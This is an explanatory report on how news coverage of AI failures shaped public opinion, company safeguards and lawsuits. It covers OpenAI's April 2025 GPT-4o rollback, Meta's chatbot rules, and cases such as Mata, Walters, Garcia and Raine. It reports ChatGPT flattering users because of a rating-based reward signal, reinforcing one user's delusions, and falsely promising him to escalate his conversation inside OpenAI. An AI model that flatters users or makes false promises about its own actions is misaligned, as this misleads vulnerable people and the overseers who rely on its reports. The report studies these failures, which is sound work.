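Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The Bayes factor was more than 147,000, meaning that the data fit a real change over 147,000 times better than no change. This is very strong evidence that their views changed, but it doesn't show by how much.

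Those readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but this result is less certain. The survey asked different questions about testing before and after the articles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the apparent change could come from the questions. The analysis also did not compare these readers with another group. The readers' ranking of developers' responsibility changed little or not at all, which suggests that frightening people about AI does not by itself lead them to blame the companies more.

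### Before and after the chatbot cases

All of these experiments measured attention or attitudes, and they measured attitudes just after participants finished reading. Someone who reports alarm in a survey may have forgotten about it by the next election. Participants also read what the researchers gave them, while people outside experiments choose their news and often see the other side's reply. Evidence closer to actual decisions comes from an experiment with mock jurors and from legislative committees' analyses that quote news stories.

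Most of the research also predates the best-known chatbot cases. The email experiment took place before ChatGPT's release, and the tweets in Schiff's study end three years before it. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* came out in 2026, but the FrameWorks Institute did the research behind it, which included 8,255 people, from December 2022 to August 2024. That was before the suicides and delusions of 2025 were in the news. Brodeur and colleagues' later experiments and those on humanlike wording did not test stories about those cases either.

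The closest thing to a test using a real, recent AI failure comes from Engagious, a message-testing firm. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of "dial tests", in which people typically turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI models hacking Hugging Face, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

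This fits the idea that a concrete event can persuade people who are unmoved by expert warnings. It also seems to differ from the email experiment, where stories did no better than expert information, though a chief executive's warning differs from a neutral fact sheet. Engagious rewrote its script between the rounds, and the full details of the hack became public in the same weeks, so the improvement could reflect better writing or news that the participants had already seen, as well as the story itself.

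Opinion has also changed since the early experiments. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about it. A new story about a chatbot death therefore reaches many people who already want more regulation. It may change few minds about whether AI needs more regulation but still influence which harm legislators regulate first, though none of these experiments measured that effect.

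## What AI companies changed after bad publicity

An AI company can respond to a damaging story within days, long before a legislature votes or most of the public has formed an opinion. The threat the story poses to the company depends partly on whether its users would leave. Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams of researchers modelled this idea mathematically to examine whether the media could push companies towards safety without help from the law.

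### Media as a "soft" regulator

Both papers use evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players earn payoffs and tend to copy whoever earns more. The simpler model has two groups, creators and users. Creators build AI products that are safe or unsafe, and safe ones cost more to build. Users adopt or refuse a product, and they lose by adopting an unsafe one. They cannot tell which products are safe, but they can follow a media outlet's advice. A careful outlet investigates and is usually right, but users pay to follow it. A careless outlet is free, and its advice is no better than chance.

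*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for each payoff. The table below applies the formulas to typical values from the paper. A creator gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product and loses 0.1 by making the product safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The careful outlet is right 90% of the time, and using it lowers the user's payoff by 0.1.

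| What the user does | Creator's payoff, safe product | Creator's payoff, unsafe product | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopts | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows the careless outlet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Follows the careful outlet | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.18 |

Only users who follow the careful outlet give a creator any reason to build safely. The others adopt or refuse equally often whatever the creator does. It follows that safety pays in this model when

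share of users who follow careful media × (2q − 1) × b > c

where q is the careful outlet's accuracy, b is what a creator earns from an adoption, and c is the cost of safety. The term 2q − 1 measures how much likelier a safe product is than an unsafe one to get a good report. With the table's values, the share of users must exceed 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.4), or about 31%. If safety cost twice as much, the share would have to exceed 63%.

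For a single company considering a single precaution, a much simplified version is that safety pays when

chance of exposure × loss from exposure > cost of safety

Suppose a $3 million test would prevent a scandal that would cost a company $40 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $2 million, so skipping the test is cheaper. At 10%, the expected loss is $4 million, which is more than the test costs. More reporters covering the subject could raise the chance of exposure that much without any change in the law.

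Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that media could sustain safe development over a wide range of settings in their model. It failed when safety or careful reporting cost too much, or when the reports were too unreliable. The result also depended on the starting mix of strategies. Of about 1.17 million starting mixes, 38.6% ended with every creator building unsafe products and every user refusing them. Smaller simulated populations, in which players sometimes switched strategy at random, could escape this outcome.

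Even the successful populations went through cycles. Once most products were safe, users had little reason to pay for careful reporting and began to adopt every product. Unsafe products then became profitable again, until enough users returned to the careful outlet.

This model takes the careful outlet for granted. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, instead treat commentators as players with interests of their own, alongside users, developers and regulators. A commentator gains reputation from correct advice and loses it from wrong advice. If users follow the advice, investigating pays when

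chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

In the model, if guesses are wrong half the time and an investigation costs 5, for example, investigating is worthwhile only when the reward for accuracy and the penalty for error add up to more than 10. When accuracy earned too little, careful reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Accurate reports about developers could replace regulation, and regulators then stopped making an effort, whereas accurate reports about regulators reinforced the need for regulation.

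Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. The models acting as commentators mostly investigated when the reward for accuracy was high enough, but this is only weak evidence of how real editors behave.

Neither paper fits its model to data from real companies, but Correia da Fonseca and colleagues do give examples. Google adjusted its AI search summaries after the story about glue on pizza, and Apple apologised and made human review of Siri recordings optional after a report in the *Guardian*. In both cases users presumably disliked what they learned. The models leave out the possibility that users won't mind what they read about, such as a chatbot's flattery.

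### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI was choosing between several candidates for the next update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the choice from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, people preferred a version that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user.

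| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders receive strange emails from users who say ChatGPT understands them as no person ever has |
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, which employees call GG |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH to all users, and complaints begin at once |
| 27 April | The company decides to withdraw HH, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
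| 28 April | A full return to GG begins, and takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of what went wrong |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy to the training rewards. OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a model, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

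Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.45. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60, and training then pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intends it. Shapira and colleagues describe this mechanism.

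OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each had looked like an improvement by itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler internal finding, that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

OpenAI admitted that it did not specifically test models for sycophancy before releasing them. The tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the company used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the scandal, but OpenAI lacked a way to enforce that rule.

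The company also had plenty of warning from research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had begun work on such tests before April but had not finished.

The two accounts differ on how clear the last warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some thought the model felt "slightly" off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In either case, OpenAI gave the A/B results more weight than the testers' judgement.

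News coverage seems to have had little effect on OpenAI's decision to withdraw HH. Users complained as soon as the update appeared, and some posted absurd examples, such as a reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI says it monitored early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday had seen enough to withdraw the update. The complaints and the company's monitoring are enough to explain the rollback. As with Twitter's cropping tool, though, some of the complaints were public, so embarrassment may have influenced the decision even if news coverage did not.

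OpenAI's treatment of GG supports this. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which included GG, the version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI withdrew HH after an outcry but kept GG, which had caused no similar reaction and had improvements in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to preserve. HH was probably worse, so the outcry can't explain the whole difference, but the case suggests that OpenAI was responding to the strength of the reaction as well as to the fault.

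The rollback therefore only partly fixed the problem. In May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read more than a million words of the transcripts and describes the episode in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation inside OpenAI.

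### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch. These concerns went well beyond the fault in the news, since the complaints about HH were not about hallucination. The company said it would stop a release because of rough measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good, a rule that would have stopped HH. It also planned to add tests of sycophancy to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations.

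The scandal evidently sped up work on the tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the main lesson inside OpenAI was that it urgently needed them. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, a team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It was weakest at spotting harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT's Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reports that the company said a later update had significantly reduced sycophancy while keeping ChatGPT's warmth.

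These results suggest that OpenAI now measures sycophancy and trains against it. They do not show that a bad score would stop a launch, as the company promised it would. The Model Spec is not enough to show this, because OpenAI released HH despite the Spec's guidance on sycophancy. System cards are also limited evidence, because OpenAI said it publishes them for big new launches, and the April update was one of several routine changes to a model already in use. The best evidence would be a release that OpenAI delayed because of the model's personality, despite favorable A/B test results.

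But OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to make ChatGPT friendlier. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

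This is a serious problem for the theory of soft regulation. In the model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, accurate reporting brings more users to a safe product. With sycophancy, some users preferred the less safe product, so a company that made its product safer risked losing them. To encourage safety, a news story would then have to drive away more users than the flattery attracts, or hurt the company in some other way, such as through investors, employees or courts.

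A company can change a model and test it before release without finding its faults in advance. In October 2026 David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and criticised the company in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

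Robinson is one critic with a dispute to explain, but he was well placed to see how launches worked. OpenAI supported part of what he wrote in its own account of the April update, where it conceded that tests would not catch everything and that real-world use would help it spot problems. If so, users or reporters will continue to find some faults before anyone at the company does.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

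Press coverage is much more likely to have changed the rules at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published a story by Jeff Horwitz about an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Dawn's summary of the findings, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules had allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

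These problems differ from the sycophancy and hallucination that researchers study. Meta had decided in these rules that its chatbots could flirt with children, so a chatbot that did so was not malfunctioning or yielding to a jailbreak. The document said that its standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" outputs, but according to Horwitz, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

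Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions earlier in August, before the story appeared. Looking only for changes made after publication would therefore miss the influence of the reporter's questions.

The case does well on all three tests of influence: the questions came before the deletion, the deletion matched their subject, and other explanations are weak. Meta's own reviewers had approved the passages, so it would be quite a coincidence if someone inside the company had independently objected to them in the same few weeks. Meta also had a reason to delete them once Horwitz had the document, because exposure was almost certain. Deleting a few passages took little effort and meant that Horwitz would report them as already gone.

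Two senators soon wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote the next day. His letter, which appears in his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. The subcommittee would examine whether Meta's AI products enabled exploitation or deception of children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. Hawley demanded records by 19 September.

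Coverage clearly prompted this inquiry, since the letter refers to the reports and repeats a line from the rules about an eight-year-old's body. But Hawley was already a critic of Meta and had a committee he could use to investigate it. He had recently led a hearing on the company's dealings with China. The story gave him a new subject and a document to cite.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote to Zuckerberg. In the letter, which his office published, he argued that Meta did not revise the rules until Reuters had made them public. Meta in fact revised them shortly before publication, after Reuters asked about them, but this small error does little to weaken his argument. Markey cited a letter about chatbots that he had sent Zuckerberg in September 2023. If a senator's concern had been enough to change Meta's behavior, the company might have been more careful about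 what it later allowed. A private document obtained by a reporter was harder to ignore than a general warning, though the earlier letter may have had effects that outsiders could not see.

In August, Meta described a change to the written rules that staff and contractors use when they train chatbots. Deleting a permission from those rules should affect later training, but it does not by itself retrain a chatbot that is already talking to teenagers. The passages on medical information and race raised separate problems that a rule about children would not solve.

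Hawley's demands are a useful guide to what evidence would show that Meta had done more than edit its rules. He asked for every version of the rules, a list of the products they governed, and records of how Meta detected and blocked sexual conversations with minors. He also asked who had decided to change the rules and "what changes were actually implemented across products". Repeated tests using teenage accounts would also help, because they would show what the chatbots did rather than what their instructions allowed.

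### Research, reviewers and later safeguards

A company can withdraw an update or delete a paragraph in a few days. Developing a test takes months, and a lasting research effort needs people who keep working on it after the news coverage ends. OpenAI's response to distressed users is the best case for comparing these three kinds of change, because the company had done some of the research before the bad publicity began.

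In 2020 OpenAI employees examined Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends with the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

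Another warning came from a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In autumn 2024 the researchers analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

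The researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. But they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, nobody acted on the idea until months later, after reports of how severely some users had been affected. ChatGPT now encourages breaks.

This is some of the best evidence that exposure changed OpenAI's priorities. The proposal and the company were the same, and the main change was the evidence of harm to real people. It is less clear how much the press contributed. The "reports" could include users' emails as well as news stories, and a company may reasonably give more weight to people in hospital than to a correlation in a survey.

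OpenAI also changed what its investigators searched for. In early 2025 they looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not check conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. By November they were searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Some of the technology for this already existed. When Adler examined Brooks's transcripts, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Detecting a problem does not ensure that anyone at the company acts on it, so the number of people who review the results matters.

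Many of the promises came in August and September 2025. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and said it was exploring one-click messages to a user's family or friends and a network of therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT. In early September it promised more protections for teenagers and people in distress by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) noted the lawsuit and a growing number of stories about suicide and murder.

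The lawsuit and the stories about it arrived too close together to separate their effects on these announcements. Neither can have started the safety work, because Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had already given colleagues a presentation in June on how his team was making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users. Earlier coverage could still have contributed, since the first widely read stories about chatbot delusions had appeared in May.

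Several of the promises led to products. Parental controls arrived in September 2025. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI chose both the standard and the test behind that figure. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) still described the contact feature as coming soon. It has since launched as Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name someone for OpenAI to notify if there is a serious risk of self-harm.

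A company may introduce a safeguard that fails when someone needs it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published in October 2026, described failures in the alerts meant for parents. Three days earlier, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's version for teenagers had failed Common Sense Media's tests in five areas. The two stories may partly describe the same tests, so they should not count as independent findings. But both appeared a year after OpenAI introduced the parental controls, so it had had ample time to fix early faults.

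OpenAI has also worked on ChatGPT's weakness in long conversations. A later version uses "safety summaries" to help it recognise risks that emerge only over several messages. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. Such a safeguard is more likely to last than one that makes the chatbot colder, because it does not give users a reason to leave.

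The evidence on staffing is less encouraging. OpenAI said in 2025 that a "small team" reviewed conversations about harming others. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes the passage, which attracted attention mainly because of the threat to users' privacy. According to OpenAI, Trusted Contact also depends on a "small team" of trained people, who review each serious warning before the company contacts anyone.

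The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI pays many more people to read chats for other reasons. Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to show that people were reading users' prompts to improve the company's models. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the number of contractors on the project in the hundreds.

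The contrast suggests that OpenAI can hire readers quickly when it wants to. It doesn't prove that the company neglects safety, because the two jobs differ. Comparing two answers to a cooking question takes less training than deciding whether a threat is real, and software can sort most conversations before a person sees them. Better answers can also be safer. Still, if reviewers are falling behind on the worst conversations, better detection will only lengthen their queue.

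Changes among the researchers are harder to interpret. Vallone, the head of OpenAI's research on mental health safety, decided to leave after the improvements of 2025. In August 2025, the leader of Model Behavior, the team that had objected to HH, moved to a new project, and the rest of the team moved under the head of post-training. Its members may have gained influence by working more closely with the people who train the models, or they may have lost some of the independence that allowed them to object. Neither change proves that the research effort shrank, but the people who had done the work left or were moved before OpenAI had carried out its promises.

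Fortune reported in June 2026 that several states were investigating possible harm to OpenAI's users, and that the company responded by pointing to its protections for children and people in difficulty. A safeguard that began as a response to bad publicity had become part of OpenAI's legal defence, so the company has a reason to keep it even when reporters lose interest.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. That is about two a day, for a product that had more than 900 million weekly users in February. The number could mean serious threats are rare, or that a small team finds few of them. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published how many conversations its software flagged, how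 many of those a person read, and how long each one waited.

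## How the names of failures work in court

Safeguards that a company adopted in response to bad publicity may help it in court, depending on the claim against it. American courts do not recognise a claim called "hallucination" or "sycophancy". Lawyers must fit each failure into an existing type of claim, which determines who is liable and what the plaintiff must prove.

| Failure | Claim or defence | Main question for the court |
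|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in a legal brief | Sanctions against the lawyer | Did the lawyer check the citations? |
| Hallucination about a real person | Defamation suit against the developer | Would a reasonable reader believe it, and was the developer at fault? |
| Sycophancy | Product liability suit against the developer | Was the design defective, and did it cause the harm? |
| Jailbreak | Defence that the user misused the product | Could the developer have foreseen the misuse? |

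### Invented citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and when Judge P. Kevin Castel asked for copies, Mata's lawyers supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up. In June Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He found that Mata's lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after he questioned whether they existed.

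Castel applied Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, which treats a lawyer's signature as a promise that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A lawyer who signs a filing without making that inquiry breaks the promise, whether a false citation in it came from an intern or a chatbot. Calling the error a hallucination therefore explains how the citation arose but does not excuse the lawyer. A reporter can present such an event as a story about an unreliable product or about careless legal work, but only the legal work matters in a sanctions hearing, where ChatGPT's maker is not a party.

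On 4 May, Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to explain themselves. The *New York Times* story that made the case famous appeared on 27 May, so news coverage did not start the proceedings. Three days after the story, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify that someone had checked any AI-written text. In the order, he warned of "hallucinations" and explained that chatbots "make stuff up". Starr told Reuters that he had begun drafting the order during a conference panel on AI, so the story may not have prompted it, despite the timing.

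Lawyers kept filing fake citations despite the publicity. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Willison wrote that he had hoped the 2023 story would "inoculate" the profession, and called that hope naive. He also discussed a database kept by the lawyer Damien Charlotin. The first two totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the third comes from Vaquill (2026), which sells legal software.

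| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks cases in which generative AI produced invented content, usually citations. It does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, and it misses invented content in briefs that nobody checks. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because better detection should also have uncovered more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is only partly convincing, since opposing lawyers check new briefs and have little reason to reread old ones.

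Charlotin lists news stories that have featured the database and notes that several judges have cited it in decisions about invented material. Reporters and judges therefore now use the same count under the same name.

Penalties vary with the lawyer's conduct. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. In Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

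These penalties may make lawyers more careful, but they don't change the software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. It also mentions a state court rule that explicitly requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, a duty Castel had already found in older rules.

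### False statements about real people

A person who sues for defamation must generally show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. A private person usually has to prove at least carelessness, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. When a language model produces the statement, the question of fault concerns the company, because the model is not a person whose knowledge a court can examine.

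In May 2023 Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found this out and published nothing, but Walters sued OpenAI.

Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia state court, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he had doubted the answer. She also found no evidence of carelessness or actual malice. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make things up was careless in itself, but Cason thought this argument would make OpenAI liable for errors however much care it took. Walters had also conceded that he had lost nothing.

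Publicity about hallucination hurts lawyers who file fake citations, because after *Mata* few can plausibly claim that they did not know the risk. In a defamation suit, however, it may help the developer, because readers who know that chatbots invent things have less reason to believe any one answer. Cason relied on ChatGPT's warnings and Riehl's doubts rather than on news stories, but another defendant could extend her reasoning to what the public has read. Taken far enough, this would mean that a company would benefit from being known to make mistakes.

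Her ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and Walters had an unusually weak case because the only person who read the statement did not believe it. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger case if it can prove what it alleges. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that AI search summaries had falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers had cancelled contracts as a result.

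The word "hallucination" does not fit every such case. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist who had almost the same name. Both sets of facts were real, so the error was combining them. A Maryland federal court put the case on hold for arbitration in October 2024.

Other plaintiffs have sued over medical answers. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. OpenAI's warnings may help it less in these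 cases than they did against Walters, because these plaintiffs say the user believed the answer and acted on it.

### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that they had designed a product that seemed human, drew her son into a sexualised relationship and lacked adequate protection for children. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output.

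In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. That ruling was narrower than the rejection of the First Amendment argument that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

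That distinction gives plaintiffs a strong reason to describe what a chatbot does as design. The distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy, which consists of words. Plaintiffs can argue that agreement is a general tendency that appears whatever the subject, and that a developer can measure and reduce it. A company can reply that people are hurt only by particular sentences and the ideas in them, not by a general tendency. Conway did not resolve this question in her ruling, and the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, before any jury had considered it.

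### *Raine* and sycophancy as a design defect

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims of strict product liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. Under California's strict liability rules, a plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused the harm need not prove that the company was careless. The company must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Whether ChatGPT counts as a product under those rules is open to dispute.

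The Raines allege that ChatGPT's agreeable behaviour was part of its design. Their complaint, as quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, lists "heightened sycophancy", which mirrors and affirms the user's emotions, alongside features such as a push for longer conversations and availability at all hours. The family calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A design claim does not require the choices to be deliberate. OpenAI has said that the sycophancy it found in April 2025 was an unintended result of training, but a product can be defective even if its maker did not intend the defect.

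The plaintiff's lawyers probably took the word "sycophancy" from OpenAI or from research. Researchers had used it for years, and OpenAI used it in public posts that spring when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. A plaintiff also gains more by quoting a defendant's own word than by quoting a reporter's. News stories repeated the term, and may have brought it to the lawyers' attention.

Later complaints copied earlier ones. Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) repeats the sentence about deliberate design choices from the Raines' complaint almost word for word, and alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings lawsuits, helped prepare both complaints.

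The GPT-4o update is of limited use as evidence for the Raines because Adam died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released it. The family must therefore show that earlier versions were defective. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update might still help them argue that a less agreeable chatbot was feasible.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. These points concern causation more than design. A court could find that the chatbot was too agreeable but that this did not cause his death.

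### A shared label for different cases

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. They asked the courts to coordinate these with *Raine* so that one judge could manage all eight. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which appears with their petition, granted the request on 3 February and covered 12 cases. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it.

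Coordination requires that the cases share important questions of fact or law. The eight people ranged in age from 16 to 48, two were minors, and five had died, yet the petition attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all of them, including Adam Raine. The lawyers who wrote it no longer represented his family by then, and the best-known accounts of his death describe suicidal thoughts, not delusions.

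The press may have influenced this label more than it influenced "sycophancy". Two months before the petition, *Wired* quoted James MacCabe suggesting the term "AI delusional disorder", and neither phrase is an established diagnosis. But the petition's footnotes on psychological harm cite academic papers, so lawyers and reporters may both have taken the idea from psychiatrists.

The label can't be treated as a medical finding about each person, because the lawyers seem to have reused standard text in the petition. It gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and lists a wrongful death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive. The lawyers also state that every case involves the same version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly in the spring of 2025.

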